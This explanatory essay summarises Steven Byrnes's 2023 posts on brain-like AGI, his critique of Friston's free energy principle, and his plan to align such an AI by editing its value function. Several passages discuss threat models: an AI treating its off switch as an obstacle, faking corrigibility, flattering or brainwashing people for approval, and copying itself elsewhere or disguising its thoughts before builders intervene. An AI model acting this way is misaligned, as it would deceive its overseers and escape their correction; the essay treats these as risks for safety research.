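# Steven Byrnes's spring 2023 posts on the free energy principle, aligning brain-like AGI, and the limits of language models

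## Byrnes's picture of the brain and the AI he expects

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher in Boston who trained as a physicist. He approaches safety through neuroscience, studying the brain's algorithms because he expects that someone will eventually build an AI that runs on similar ones. In the spring of 2023 he published three posts on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI. All three relate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including making discoveries and plans on its own.

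The earliest post, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, went up at the start of March 2023; a published reply to it is dated 3 March. In it Byrnes argues that Karl Friston's celebrated free energy principle does not help anyone understand how brains work. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, published by 14 March, asks what people should try if somebody released the algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, published on 27 April, asks whether someone who expects large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots, to stop short of transforming the world can still fear a catastrophe from AI. Byrnes expects this of LLMs and still fears a catastrophe.

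In these short posts, Byrnes assumes a picture of the brain that he had set out a year earlier in a fifteen-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He has kept revising the series, with large changes in January 2026 and smaller ones that June. "Brain-like AGI" is his name for a future AI whose learning algorithms resemble those a human brain runs within one lifetime.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

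Byrnes sorts brain tissue by whether it starts out useful. Some systems, in his phrase, "learn from scratch", meaning that they are useless until they learn. A new flash drive holds nothing worth reading until someone writes to it, and a neural network with random initial settings labels photographs at random until training adjusts those settings. He hypothesizes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume also learns from scratch: the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, including the striatum. In the third post of the series, *Two subsystems*, he calls these regions the learning subsystem, whose outputs early in life are useless, perhaps a random twitch.

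The genome still has to supply the wiring plan and the learning rules, so this is not quite a blank slate. Similarly, a programmer has to write a learning algorithm before it can learn anything.

The remaining tenth or less, basically the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, code that carries out specific requirements, such as attaching a certain form to every Californian tax return. One circuit produces goosebumps when the body is cold. Another causes vomiting by contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones. When the body is underfed, the steering subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and cuts back on growth and fertility. Some of these circuits work without any learning. A mouse could easily die before it learned by trial and error to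 flee from birds, but its brainstem has a detector for an expanding dark blob overhead, which usually means a bird, and the detector feeds straight into a running-away circuit.

The subsystem is named for its other job, sending training signals to the learning subsystem. Humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex. Byrnes says, while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a human learns to pursue social status and a squirrel learns to bury nuts because their brainstems reward different things.

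A small child who has never eaten a sweet has nothing in her cortex yet that represents sweets. But her brainstem already has a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue and triggers a reward, so her first sweet is rewarding before she has any idea what it is.

For this to work, the steering subsystem needs its own senses. Taste signals go to both the gustatory cortex and a nucleus in the medulla, and visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees, and writes that he would put two sensory systems into an AGI. Because the cortex learns from scratch, nothing fixes in advance which of its cells will come to represent sugar or snakes. The genome therefore cannot attach an inborn reaction to those cells, and needs an inborn detector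 to trigger it instead.

Two findings fit the division, though neither shows that the cortex starts out with no built-in knowledge. Byrnes points to the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning-from-scratch cortex and striatum. It makes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs, which fits the idea that flexible intelligence takes a great deal of learning machinery. A neuroscience researcher sympathetic to Byrnes, writing in the magazine Asterisk, cites a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types sit in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and left the rest fairly generic. The same researcher calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

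The main doubt is whether the brain divides so cleanly. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that evolution built specific abilities into the cortex too. Experience can also cause lasting changes in the hypothalamus, which seem to make a rat more aggressive after it has won fights. Byrnes answers that newborn animals' skills, such as a foal's walking, come from the brainstem and hypothalamus, not from a cortex that evolution has already trained. He says the change in the rat's hypothalamus is closer to keeping a tally than to running a learning algorithm.

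He also distinguishes his picture from the similar but discredited "triune brain", in which a rational new brain sits on top of an old reptilian one. In his version, the earliest vertebrates already had simpler forms of both parts half a billion years ago.

### Learning what is so and learning what is good

In self-supervised learning, a learner predicts the next piece of data and corrects its model when the prediction fails. A child who expects a falling ball to bounce, but hears it land with a thud, will expect a thud the next time. She needs no teacher, because the right answer arrives a moment after her prediction. LLMs get most of their initial training this way, by predicting the next fragment of text.

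Byrnes thinks the cortex, working with the thalamus, uses prediction errors to build a world-model, a learned store of what exists and what leads to what. He considers this much uncontroversial and opens *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* by endorsing it. After a few birthday parties, a child's world-model includes sweets, with their wrappers, their rustle and the taste that follows. This knowledge alone gives her no reason to reach for them.

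Wanting requires a different algorithm, reinforcement learning (RL), which learns which actions to take from a signal of how good or bad the outcome was. Suppose she eats a third sweet when she could have gone out to play. She gets an outcome and a signal of this sort, but she never finds out what she ought to have done. Byrnes contrasts this with prediction, where an error comes with detailed information about how each part of the prediction was wrong, so the learner can correct all those parts at once. A reward scores only the action taken, so the learner has to explore other actions to find out how good they are.

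Byrnes relies constantly on the distinction RL researchers make between the reward function and the value function. The reward function is the built-in signal that scores what happens, and he places its source in the brain's steering subsystem. The value function is a learned estimate of how good a thought, plan or situation is, and he places it mainly in the striatum. A child is born with rewards for sugar and penalties for nausea, but she has to learn that sweets are good and dentists are not.

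In the simplest textbook scheme, called temporal difference learning, each experience changes the value estimate like this:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the current estimate of a situation's value, r is the reward just received, and V′ is the estimate for the next situation. The discount γ, usually a little below one, makes the future count for slightly less, and α sets the speed of learning. If things go better than expected, the term in brackets is positive and V rises. Because the formula includes V′, value also spreads backwards in time. For example, the rustle of a wrapper starts to seem good because a sweet tends to follow it.

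Byrnes thinks the brain does something closely related, but he warns against taking the textbook version literally. In textbooks, reward usually depends only on the situation and the action, but he argues that in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

Byrnes uses "model-based reinforcement learning" (RL) in a deliberately minimal sense, for an agent that learns a world-model, plans with it, and learns from rewards what to aim for. For example, you know that jumping in the lake would make you wet and cold, and you dislike being cold, so you don't jump. Programs such as MuZero, which DeepMind built to play board games and video games, already do model-based RL, but he believes the brain runs a variety that nobody has yet invented.

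### Think a thought, weigh it, keep it or drop it

Byrnes uses "valence" to mean the positive or negative value the brain currently assigns to a thought. He uses "thought" broadly, for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, such as seeing a bowl, remembering a party or planning to stand up. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* he simplifies decision-making to a loop of thinking a thought, noticing its valence and repeating, which the series describes at greater length.

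The child is at another party, and her cortex produces the thought "I'm going to have one more". Her world-model limits what she can think; for example, she cannot see a bowl that isn't there. Within those limits, past rewards shape which thoughts come up.

The steering subsystem has no circuits for parties, sweets, debt or soy sauce, so it needs a way to interpret the cortex's thoughts about them. Byrnes's solution is a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, that he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a single steering signal from activity in the cortex. Together they turn the thought of one more sweet into a sort of scorecard that the inborn circuits can use: sugar on the tongue very likely, tears unlikely, overall valence high. The writer in Asterisk gives the example of an adult who feels ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they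 admire. The brainstem has no representation of scientists, but an assessor can learn which thoughts tend to come before the relevant inborn reaction.

The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and the state of the gut. It can accept the estimated valence or override it. If the result is strongly positive, the thought persists and starts to control her muscles. If it is strongly negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.

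She has one more, and then eight more. That evening she is sick.

Nausea is an inborn penalty, and the brain has to assign it to something. Byrnes suggests that by default the brain credits or blames whatever thought is active when a signal arrives, which in this case might be the thought of the bathroom floor. But it attaches nausea to tastes from a few hours earlier, presumably because a toxic food takes about that long to cause trouble, so the sweets lose value. As an invented example, suppose that sweets had a value of 8, the nausea counts as −10, α is 0.3 and nothing further follows. The new value is 8 + 0.3 × (−10 − 8), or 2.6.

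At the next party she recognises the bowl at once and correctly predicts the taste. If anything, she knows more about sweets than before. But the thought of eating one now has a weak valence, the thought of the trampoline comes right after it, and she chooses the trampoline. She can like sweets less without getting worse at predicting them because separate algorithms, with separate error signals, train her beliefs and her desires.

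Byrnes traces both a hunger striker's hunger and their wish for freedom to inborn drives. The striker may feel that hunger is a mere urge and that the wish for freedom comes from reason, but Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to see this as a conflict between a rational cortex and an impulsive brainstem. He argues that any chain of reasons for valuing freedom must eventually end in something that just feels good or bad. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability as well as aggression. These findings support his view of simple social behaviour, but explaining a hunger strike requires a much longer account, and the parts he has sketched remain unconfirmed.

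### Why he prepares for an AI built this way

If all human desires trace back to the reward function, then what a brain-like AGI wants will depend heavily on its own reward function, which its builders can write however they like. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, becomes very good at winning chess if it is rewarded for winning, and it would become very good at losing if it were rewarded for that instead.

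In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes expects builders to include whatever general intelligence requires, such as a curiosity drive early in training, and then add goals they choose, such as inventing a better solar cell or increasing a company's bank balance. The inborn drives behind compassion and guilt would be missing by default, because nobody knows how to program them. Byrnes thinks an AI without them would still be intelligent. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, who lack some of the usual social instincts yet understand the world well. They show that intelligence is possible without some social instincts, but they are weaker evidence about a mind that never had any.

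So the AI he expects could learn much as a brain does but have goals very different from a human's. He studies this scenario, which he calls a "threat model" in the 2023 plan, to prepare for it, and he does not recommend that anyone build such an AI. He argues that preparation is worthwhile because nobody knows which algorithms will lead to AGI, and the brain's algorithms, which already support science and engineering, are at least a plausible candidate. He also holds the stronger view that AGI will probably come this way, since he expects LLMs to fall short, but the argument for preparing doesn't depend on that view.

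Preparing for this kind of AI requires knowing something about it in advance. Byrnes thinks this is possible because learning algorithms are far simpler than what they produce. Many people can train a network to recognise a fish, but no one can explain what each of its hundred million parameters contributes. He thinks researchers could likewise copy the brain's way of learning long before they understood an adult brain.

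In the January 2026 revision, Byrnes responds to the obvious objection that RL programs misbehave all the time and researchers cope by switching them off, adjusting the reward and training them again. He agrees that this works and expects it to keep working for a good while, with ever more impressive results, until an AI plans well enough to treat the off switch as another obstacle to overcome. He estimates that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could be more than 25 or less than 5.

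## The case against the free energy principle

If separate algorithms train a person's beliefs and desires, a theory that explains both with one quantity is a poor guide to how the brain works. The best-known theory of this kind comes from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. According to his free energy principle (FEP), anything that keeps itself intact, from a bacterium to a person, behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called variational free energy.

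### One quantity for perceiving and acting

In this literature, "surprise" has a technical meaning. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), so the less probable a model makes an observation, the more surprising it is. Surprise is usually too hard to compute, because one would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced o. Variational free energy, F, is easier to compute and never falls below surprise:

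F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) ≥ −ln p(o)

Here s is a possible hidden cause, and the sum runs over all such causes. The model assigns o and s the joint probability p(o, s), and the system currently assigns s the probability q(s). D measures how far q(s) is from p(s | o), the correct probability by Bayes's rule. D is never negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise.

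Suppose a child hears a paper bag rustle. One bag in five holds sweets, and 90 percent of the bags with sweets make this rustle, as do 10 percent of the others. The rustle therefore had a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35. If she still thinks there is a 20 percent chance of sweets, F is 1.86. If she raises it to 69 percent, as Bayes's rule requires, F drops to 1.35. No change of belief can lower F further, so to reduce it more she has to act to get a less surprising observation.

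Active inference is a related theory of action. An active inference agent has beliefs about the present and the future. Its beliefs about the future are a probability distribution over what it will observe, and they are also its goals. It chooses actions that minimize "expected free energy", which roughly means actions that will make those beliefs come true and leave little ambiguity about the state of the world.

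Byrnes accepts much of the neuroscience around these ideas. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, he agrees that the cortex learns from prediction errors and interprets its inputs by something like Bayesian inference. In one optical illusion, for example, people see a blue-tinted disc where the background is uniformly white. He also agrees that people's own actions are part of the model, since someone who is about to stand up predicts that their head will move. He doesn't mind if a researcher's equations for the cortex include a term called variational free energy, because such a hypothesis could turn out to be false. *A preposterous principle?* describes a similar cut-down version, in which hypothesis-testing explains visual illusions but not action, and notes that versions of it have appeared many times in philosophy and vision science. But Byrnes rejects a unified theory of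 the whole brain, including even the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart rate.

### True by definition

Byrnes calls the FEP an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that Friston and other proponents agree. This alone doesn't make it worthless, since every mathematical theorem is a tautology in the same sense. But it does mean he is free to ignore it, because anything that follows from the FEP also follows directly from its premises, which are roughly that a thing holds its body together and keeps its internal conditions steady. The case for using the FEP therefore depends on whether it is useful.

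Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is useful. A physicist can show without it that a molecule drifting alone in space conserves angular momentum, but she will end up writing out something very like the theorem's proof. Byrnes has yet to see a specific claim about the brain's algorithms that leads anyone back to the FEP in this way.

Beren Millidge, one of the proponents he cites, proposes a similar standard in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). Physicists derive the laws of motion from a principle of least action. Millidge invents a "Principle of Prime Action", under which the action is always a prime number. Nobody could refute it, because one can construct equations to fit any observed motion. Least action is still better, because it generally leads to simple equations.

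Byrnes also suggests testing claims about what the FEP implies for organisms against an imagined, very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment and has no machinery for learning. The FEP applies to it as much as to any other organism, so the FEP can't imply that organisms learn, although writers often say that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimize free energy.

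Byrnes thinks the free energy principle is a bad place to start on human curiosity or borderline personality disorder, since it fits bacteria equally well. One commenter replied that the laws of physics also apply to everything. Byrnes admitted that his line had been a bit unfair but defended the point behind it. He argued that the laws of physics and a starting state determine everything that happens next, whereas the need to stay alive doesn't determine whether an animal explores a dark room.

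Another commenter parodied the post by replacing the FEP with Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of classical physics. The commenter argued that it too is nearly a tautology, applies to both atoms and stars, and is often harder to picture than particles moving in space. Byrnes answered that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test, because anyone who does quantum mechanics or looks for conserved quantities will run into it, and that nobody claims stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics". In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) examine the common claim that the FEP is related to Hamilton's principle, a version of the principle of least action. They find the nature of the relationship unclear and reject the idea that the FEP is a new Hamilton's principle.

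Byrnes may even be conceding too much. A commenter who had studied the primary sources at length could not find a statement and proof of the FEP like those that textbooks give for Noether's theorem, and asked what sort of thing it was if it was neither falsifiable nor a theorem. Biehl and Pollock (2020) identify specific errors in published derivations, but say these errors don't conclusively show that the general ideas are not worth pursuing. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley later argued that the usual formulation is uninformative about the behavior of many physical systems. Sakthivadivel's reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), grants that their derivations are largely correct but defends the principle. Proponents have since moved to a formulation based on a system's whole path through time. Byrnes learned about the FEP mainly from five books for general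 readers and may be judging an older version, but a sounder derivation would not answer his complaint about the principle's usefulness.

### Defining an agent

Jeff Beck, a commenter who defends the FEP, is happy to call it a tautology because he sees it as a definition. He says researchers are trying to explain in the language of physics what an agent is and how matter can have beliefs. They begin with a "Markov blanket", the boundary of sensations and actions that separates a thing from its surroundings, and classify agents by the statistics of that boundary. Beck compares this to set theory, where mathematicians thought it obvious that any property defines a set until they tried to formalize the idea and found Russell's paradox. Trying to formalize "belief" might reveal a similar problem.

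He finds RL unsuited to this job. RL combines beliefs with a reward function to produce behaviour, so when a model mispredicts someone's behaviour, the researcher can't tell whether the beliefs or the reward function was wrong.

Byrnes replies that RL is a family of algorithms and was never meant to define an agent. If he understands a robot's algorithm thoroughly, he can work out what the robot will do without settling what it "believes". He would be interested in a definition of an agent that included him and excluded rocks and flames. He would try to restate it without the FEP, and if he couldn't, he would have the first good reason he had seen to talk about the FEP. Beck grants that the FEP adds little for someone who wants to build better agents, and calls it "physics inspired philosophy of mind".

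Beck suggests one use for the principle in AI safety. Engineers could record how often people take various actions and get various outcomes, train an AI to match those frequencies, and then nudge it towards better outcomes while keeping its actions typical of humans. Byrnes doubts that anyone could collect the data. Most important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and the outcomes people want from AGI, such as new inventions, have never happened.

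### The thermostat and the lizard

Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) answers the post point by point. Leventov accepts that the FEP is only a mathematical framework, but says that active inference is a substantive theory of agency. It adds the assumptions that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it chooses actions to fulfil them. He agrees with Byrnes that the literature glosses over the step from one to the other.

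Byrnes asked for an example of something that the free energy principle covers but that is not an active inference agent. He had expected a room with a mechanical thermostat to qualify, but Leventov counts the thermostat as an active inference agent. This makes it hard to see what the extra assumptions rule out.

The thermostat is also Byrnes's main example of why the theory doesn't help. A metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when the room gets too cold. In active inference terms, the system "predicts" a steady temperature and makes the prediction come true. In a quiz, Byrnes asks what happens if the coil sticks, or if the heater can switch on only once an hour. He also asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater, which runs either only when both call for heat or when at least one does.

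Someone who thinks of a thermostat as a feedback loop can quickly work out how each change affects the room. A sticky coil switches late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely. With two thermostats side by side, set to 18 and 21 degrees, the room stays near 18 if both must call for heat and near 21 if either is enough. With the hourly limit, the room can get cold before the heater is able to switch on. One has to solve this control problem before saying which temperature the paired thermostats "predict".

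Byrnes expects that people would do worse on the quiz if they thought in terms of active inference, but he has not tested this. His evidence is his own experience designing a complicated control system and that of the many engineers he has worked with, none of whom mentioned active inference. When questioned, Leventov agreed that describing a real thermostat this way is unhelpful, but maintained that it is not incorrect. He thinks control theory is inadequate for brains and neural networks, which nobody designed part by part. Byrnes answers that he isn't proposing control theory as a theory of the brain either. He wants to call a circuit that regulates body fat a feedback loop if it is one, but he sees no more need for a single theory of every brain circuit than for a single theory of both shoulders and kidneys.

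His second example is a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. In the current version of the post, revised in June 2026, the lizard's brain literally runs PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and the reward is the negative square of the gap between its body temperature and a set point. If the set point is 35 degrees, a lizard at 31 gets a reward of −16. On a sunny rock it reaches 34 and gets a reward of −1, so the algorithm makes it more likely to choose the rock next time. Saying that the lizard predicts a temperature of 35 and acts to make this true describes the same behaviour, but leaves out the reward, the learning rule and everything else one would need to repair or copy the lizard.

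Leventov first objected that imposing RL on a lizard is no more justified than imposing active inference, and that active inference is the more general theory because it includes RL as a special case. Byrnes pointed out that he had stipulated what was in this lizard's brain. Leventov conceded that he had missed this, but still thought the broader view useful for defining ideas such as agency. The example shows that two descriptions can fit the same behaviour while only one describes the mechanism, but it doesn't show which mechanism real lizards have.

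### Predicting, choosing and wanting

Byrnes complains that FEP writers blur two kinds of prediction, which he calls explicit and implicit. A weather-forecasting computer makes explicit predictions. It produces a signal meant to match a later one, and when the two disagree, its model needs correcting. A thermostat implicitly predicts that the room will be at the set temperature, but when the room is too cold, it turns on the heat instead of correcting a model. Byrnes thinks that blurring the two obscures the cortex's remarkable ability to make explicit predictions, which a thermostat lacks.

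Leventov objected that Byrnes had not defined his terms. The 2026 revision gives a fuller definition, which excludes "predictions" that come true because the predictor interfered with the outcome. Proponents often say that they are only describing how things look from outside. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) refers to control systems that "look as if" they infer the disturbances acting on them, and Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, uses the same phrase for people's apparent mental shortcuts. This wording makes the FEP easier to defend, but a theory of how things look from outside doesn't specify which algorithm is running inside.

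Byrnes argues for two algorithms because a failed prediction reveals the right answer in a way that a bad action doesn't. He agrees that one equation can cover both cases, but denies that one algorithm can. Leventov replies that perception exists to guide action, so researchers should study the combined system as well as its parts. Byrnes doesn't object to simplified models, but he expects their users to say where they fail. Leventov did so. For instance, he thinks active inference copes badly with beliefs that don't fit together, and he calls it "doomed" as a general theory in the way that Newtonian mechanics is, meaning it is ultimately wrong but still useful.

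The argument from error signals doesn't fully separate beliefs from desires because, as Byrnes notes, the value function also gets an error signal when rewards arrive. Only the choice of actions lacks one. To separate the value function from the world-model, he relies on his claim that they are centred on different parts of the brain.

In December 2024 Byrnes added a simpler argument, that wanting something is different from expecting it. A child can want a pony she knows she won't get, and expect a dentist appointment she doesn't want. Byrnes thinks this contradicts the foundation of active inference, the idea that goals are beliefs about the future, and he has not seen anyone deal with it in a way that makes sense to him.

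A possible answer appears in Leventov's discussion with another commenter. He explained that in active inference, "belief" is a technical term for any probability distribution. An agent could therefore have one distribution for what it prefers and another for what it forecasts. This removes the contradiction but restores the ordinary distinction between wanting and expecting. The commenter asked why not just use a utility function, which scores outcomes. Leventov said that real goals are never that precise, and that one can recover a utility function anyway by taking the logarithm of the preferred probabilities.

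### Neurons playing Pong

Leventov offered DishBrain as an example of something that is hard to explain without active inference. In this experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew around a million cortical cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip connected to a simplified game of Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode gave the ball's height, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball neared the paddle. Activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation after a hit, and four seconds of stimulation at random places and times after a miss. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

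The team compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 over 399 sessions. Rallies grew longer in both mouse and human cultures, and by the later period both beat all the controls, which were chips without cells, cultures that received no stimulation, and a simulated paddle driven by noise. The human cultures' improvement had a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A p-value that small is only possible if each session counts as an independent data point, but the 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures. The human cultures had also started out worse than the empty chips, so some of their improvement only brought them up to the chips' level. Kagan and colleagues call their evidence for the theory supportive but not conclusive. They also report that the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

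A commenter on Leventov's post thought that the average rally lasted only about one hit, even though the paddle seemed to fill almost half the screen. Leventov admitted that he had only skimmed the paper. Byrnes believes that the cells did not learn Pong and accuses the researchers of p-hacking and cherry-picking. He linked to a published critique but accepted a commenter's point that it disputes only words such as "sentience", so only informal complaints support his accusation.

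His objection to the design is stronger. The stimulation after a miss was random, but it also had twice the voltage of the stimulation after a hit and a much lower frequency. If the cells did learn, he would guess that it was because of these differences rather than predictability. In 486 further sessions that bear on this, some cultures got silence after a miss, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. Late in the session, these cultures did better than those with no feedback at all, as the theory would suggest, but they showed no significant improvement over time.

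A later study from Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, doesn't resolve the dispute. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared cultures with three RL algorithms, including PPO, and gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. The cultures had longer average rallies. But 70 rallies is very little training for such algorithms, and their average rally length did not improve significantly. The result suggests that the cells learn from less experience than the algorithms, but doesn't show whether they do so by active inference.

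Byrnes says that even a convincing DishBrain result would not change his mind. He sees the cortex as an intricate learning machine, and compares studying loose neurons to understand it to taking a car apart, shaking the pieces in a dumpster and seeing whether it drives. He also thinks everyday life refutes the idea that brains act to minimize prediction error, since people pay to be baffled by stage magicians. An animal that only wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark room. Defenders reply that by "surprise" they mean something more complicated than failing to predict what comes next. Byrnes answers that, if so, they can't also cite DishBrain, because surprise in that experiment did mean failing to predict what comes next.

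### Wishful thinking

Byrnes gives another reason to keep beliefs and desires separate. A mind that wants things could make itself feel better by believing that it already has them. People sometimes do this, but much less than they could. Byrnes observes, for example, that he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash.

Byrnes attributes this to the brain training beliefs and desires separately. Training doesn't reward the world-model for pleasant beliefs or the value function for overestimating rewards. So when someone finds their wallet empty, they change their belief about what's in it but still want money.

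If goals are a kind of belief, the theory needs some other rule for when the agent should revise a belief to fit the evidence and when it should change the world instead. An agent with separate distributions for preferences and forecasts could have such a rule, so wishful thinking doesn't refute every form of active inference. But Byrnes thinks the solutions he has seen from FEP writers make the problem worse. One of the first books he read on the subject was Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, which draws on similar ideas, and he says much of his later progress came from unlearning it. If he is right about the brain, it should be possible to change a brain-like AGI's goals without damaging its knowledge.

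## How to give a brain-like AGI one chosen value

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes proposes to leave the AI's knowledge alone and edit what it likes. "Alignment" here means getting an AI to want what its makers intend. He has no strong reason to think the plan would work or that it would fail. He aims only for a future much better than today's world, which could still be far short of the best possible one. He is nonetheless more hopeful than Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, whom he reads as at least 90 percent confident that nobody will get an AI anywhere near an intended goal. Byrnes also expects the plan to occur immediately to anyone who develops a brain-like AGI, so it deserves scrutiny even if it is bad.

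### Falling in love with the moon

Suppose that at an impressionable age you hear the coolest person you can imagine, real or fictional, say that the moon is the best thing there is, and you are completely won over. From then on you spend more time looking at the moon. You might collect moon trading cards, and if NASA wants volunteers to go there, you apply. If a supervillain plans to blow up the moon, you want to stop him.

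You have learned almost nothing new about the moon. In Byrnes's terms, your value function has changed, so that thoughts involving the moon now have a high valence. As a simple model, he treats a thought as made of parts and its valence as a weighted average of theirs:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the valence of one part, and each w is that part's weight in the thought. To use invented numbers, in the thought of a moon poster on your bedroom wall, the moon might have a weight of 0.5, a poster on the wall 0.3, and a white circle on a black background 0.2. Before your conversion their valences are 1, 2 and 0, so the thought's valence is 1.1. The conversion raises the moon's valence to 9 and changes nothing else, which raises the thought's valence to 5.1. The weights depend on what you are paying attention to. If you are mostly thinking about the wall, they might be 0.2,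 0.6 and 0.2, and the thought's valence after the conversion would be 3.

It is odd to call the moon good, because it is neither a plan you can carry out nor a state of the world you can bring about. Byrnes agrees that a smart person who valued the moon would notice this, but he doubts that they would stop valuing it. Their reasons, like the hunger striker's, have to end somewhere, and they end with the moon being good. He thinks the ability to value a concept on its own is part of the brain's learning algorithm, and that future AGIs may plausibly have it too.

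The supervillain is a problem for the additive model. The thought of blowing up the moon contains the moon, so under that model it should be attractive. In 2023 Byrnes suggested that such a thought has two steps, first with the moon and then without it, and that the brain responds to the change, somewhat as the temporal difference formula does. With the invented numbers, going from 9 to 0 is a change of −9. He was somewhat unsure about the details.

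The pleasant thoughts of an enemy's defeat and of avoiding traffic raise the same difficulty. One reader objected that Byrnes was inventing concepts to save the model from counterexamples. In June 2026 he rewrote his account, and he now applies the sum only to the brain's learned guess at a thought's valence, which the steering subsystem can override. An inborn social drive can therefore make an enemy's defeat feel good even though the enemy's own valence is low. Someone who looks forward to avoiding traffic may just be picturing clear roads, or may be switching between thoughts of the traffic jam and relief at its absence. He is still unsure of the details.

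This revision matters for the plan because, if inborn drives also explain part of a moon-lover's horror at losing the moon, an AI without those drives might love something but not mind losing it much.

### From the moon to human flourishing

Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as his example of a value to install. The builders first train the AGI in the ordinary way until it has a basic understanding of the world and can make plans. By then it will have seen a lot of human language, and it needs a concept of human flourishing to understand people who use the phrase.

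Next, they look for that concept inside the network. They might play it videos and record which neurons are active when somebody says "human flourishing". They then use interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents, to check whether those neurons represent the concept. To do this, they find out when else the neurons are active and trace their connections. Once satisfied, they edit the value function so that this pattern of activity has an extremely high valence.

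Byrnes first suggests setting the valence of everything else to zero, to be safe. But then the AI would see no appeal in recharging its battery. An all-knowing agent could still choose to recharge, because it would see that recharging eventually leads to more human flourishing and would find that combined thought appealing. A real agent can't work out every useful habit from scratch each time. So he proposes letting the old valences fade gradually while the AI's normal learning gives new ones to whatever helps. If keeping a to-do list repeatedly serves human flourishing, the list itself becomes somewhat appealing.

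Byrnes considered two other targets. One is "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. He cannot picture what it would look like. The things most similar to CEV in his own mind are philosophical blog posts, so an AI that judged plans by their resemblance to the concept would have little to guide it. He also thinks the target has to be a single unit in the world-model, which rules out long philosophical formulas. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he still says he doesn't know how to make an idea like CEV a brain-like AGI's goal.

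A "corrigible" AI helps people and lets them correct it or switch it off. To find the concept "I am being corrigible and helpful", the builders would have to catch the AI being sincerely corrigible, but an AI that was only pretending would look the same from outside. By contrast, they can find the concept of human flourishing by watching how the AI responds to other people's words. Byrnes was also slightly sceptical that a docile helper is the right goal. In 2026 he added that an AI motivated by people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one motivated by their eventual approval would brainwash them.

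### Where the plan could fail

The builders might tag the wrong concept. Neurons that respond to the words "human flourishing" in a video might represent a person saying those words, and the AI would then want a world full of people saying them. Byrnes relies on interpretability to catch this mistake. He adds that the AI must learn that the real world is real and videos are not, which might require training it in a robot body and could put its builders behind their competitors.

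Research on LLMs gives some support to this step. Venkatesh (2026), who studies valence in LLMs, cites earlier findings that these models represent abstract concepts as directions in their internal activity. A commenter on the plan pointed to studies in which image models with no emotions of their own predicted how pleasant people find a picture. An AGI would therefore plausibly have a concept of human flourishing that researchers could locate. But Venkatesh also notes that researchers have mostly studied emotional content in LLMs by reading it out or observing behaviour, and much less often by intervening on it. A pattern that reliably accompanies a concept may not be the one the AI uses when it decides what to do.

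The evidence on editing is weaker. In 2024 Anthropic researchers amplified a pattern representing the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of Claude, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. This is like making someone think about the moon all day, whereas Byrnes wants to change how attractive the thought is when it occurs. An LLM in ordinary use also has no separate value function to edit.

Timing is another risk, because the AI must understand human flourishing before it is able and willing to copy itself elsewhere or disguise its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between the two, and that the builders will act during it. They could keep the AI isolated, or begin with purely self-supervised learning, which doesn't change its desires. He says the problem doesn't seem unsolvable, but he gives no evidence about how long the gap would last.

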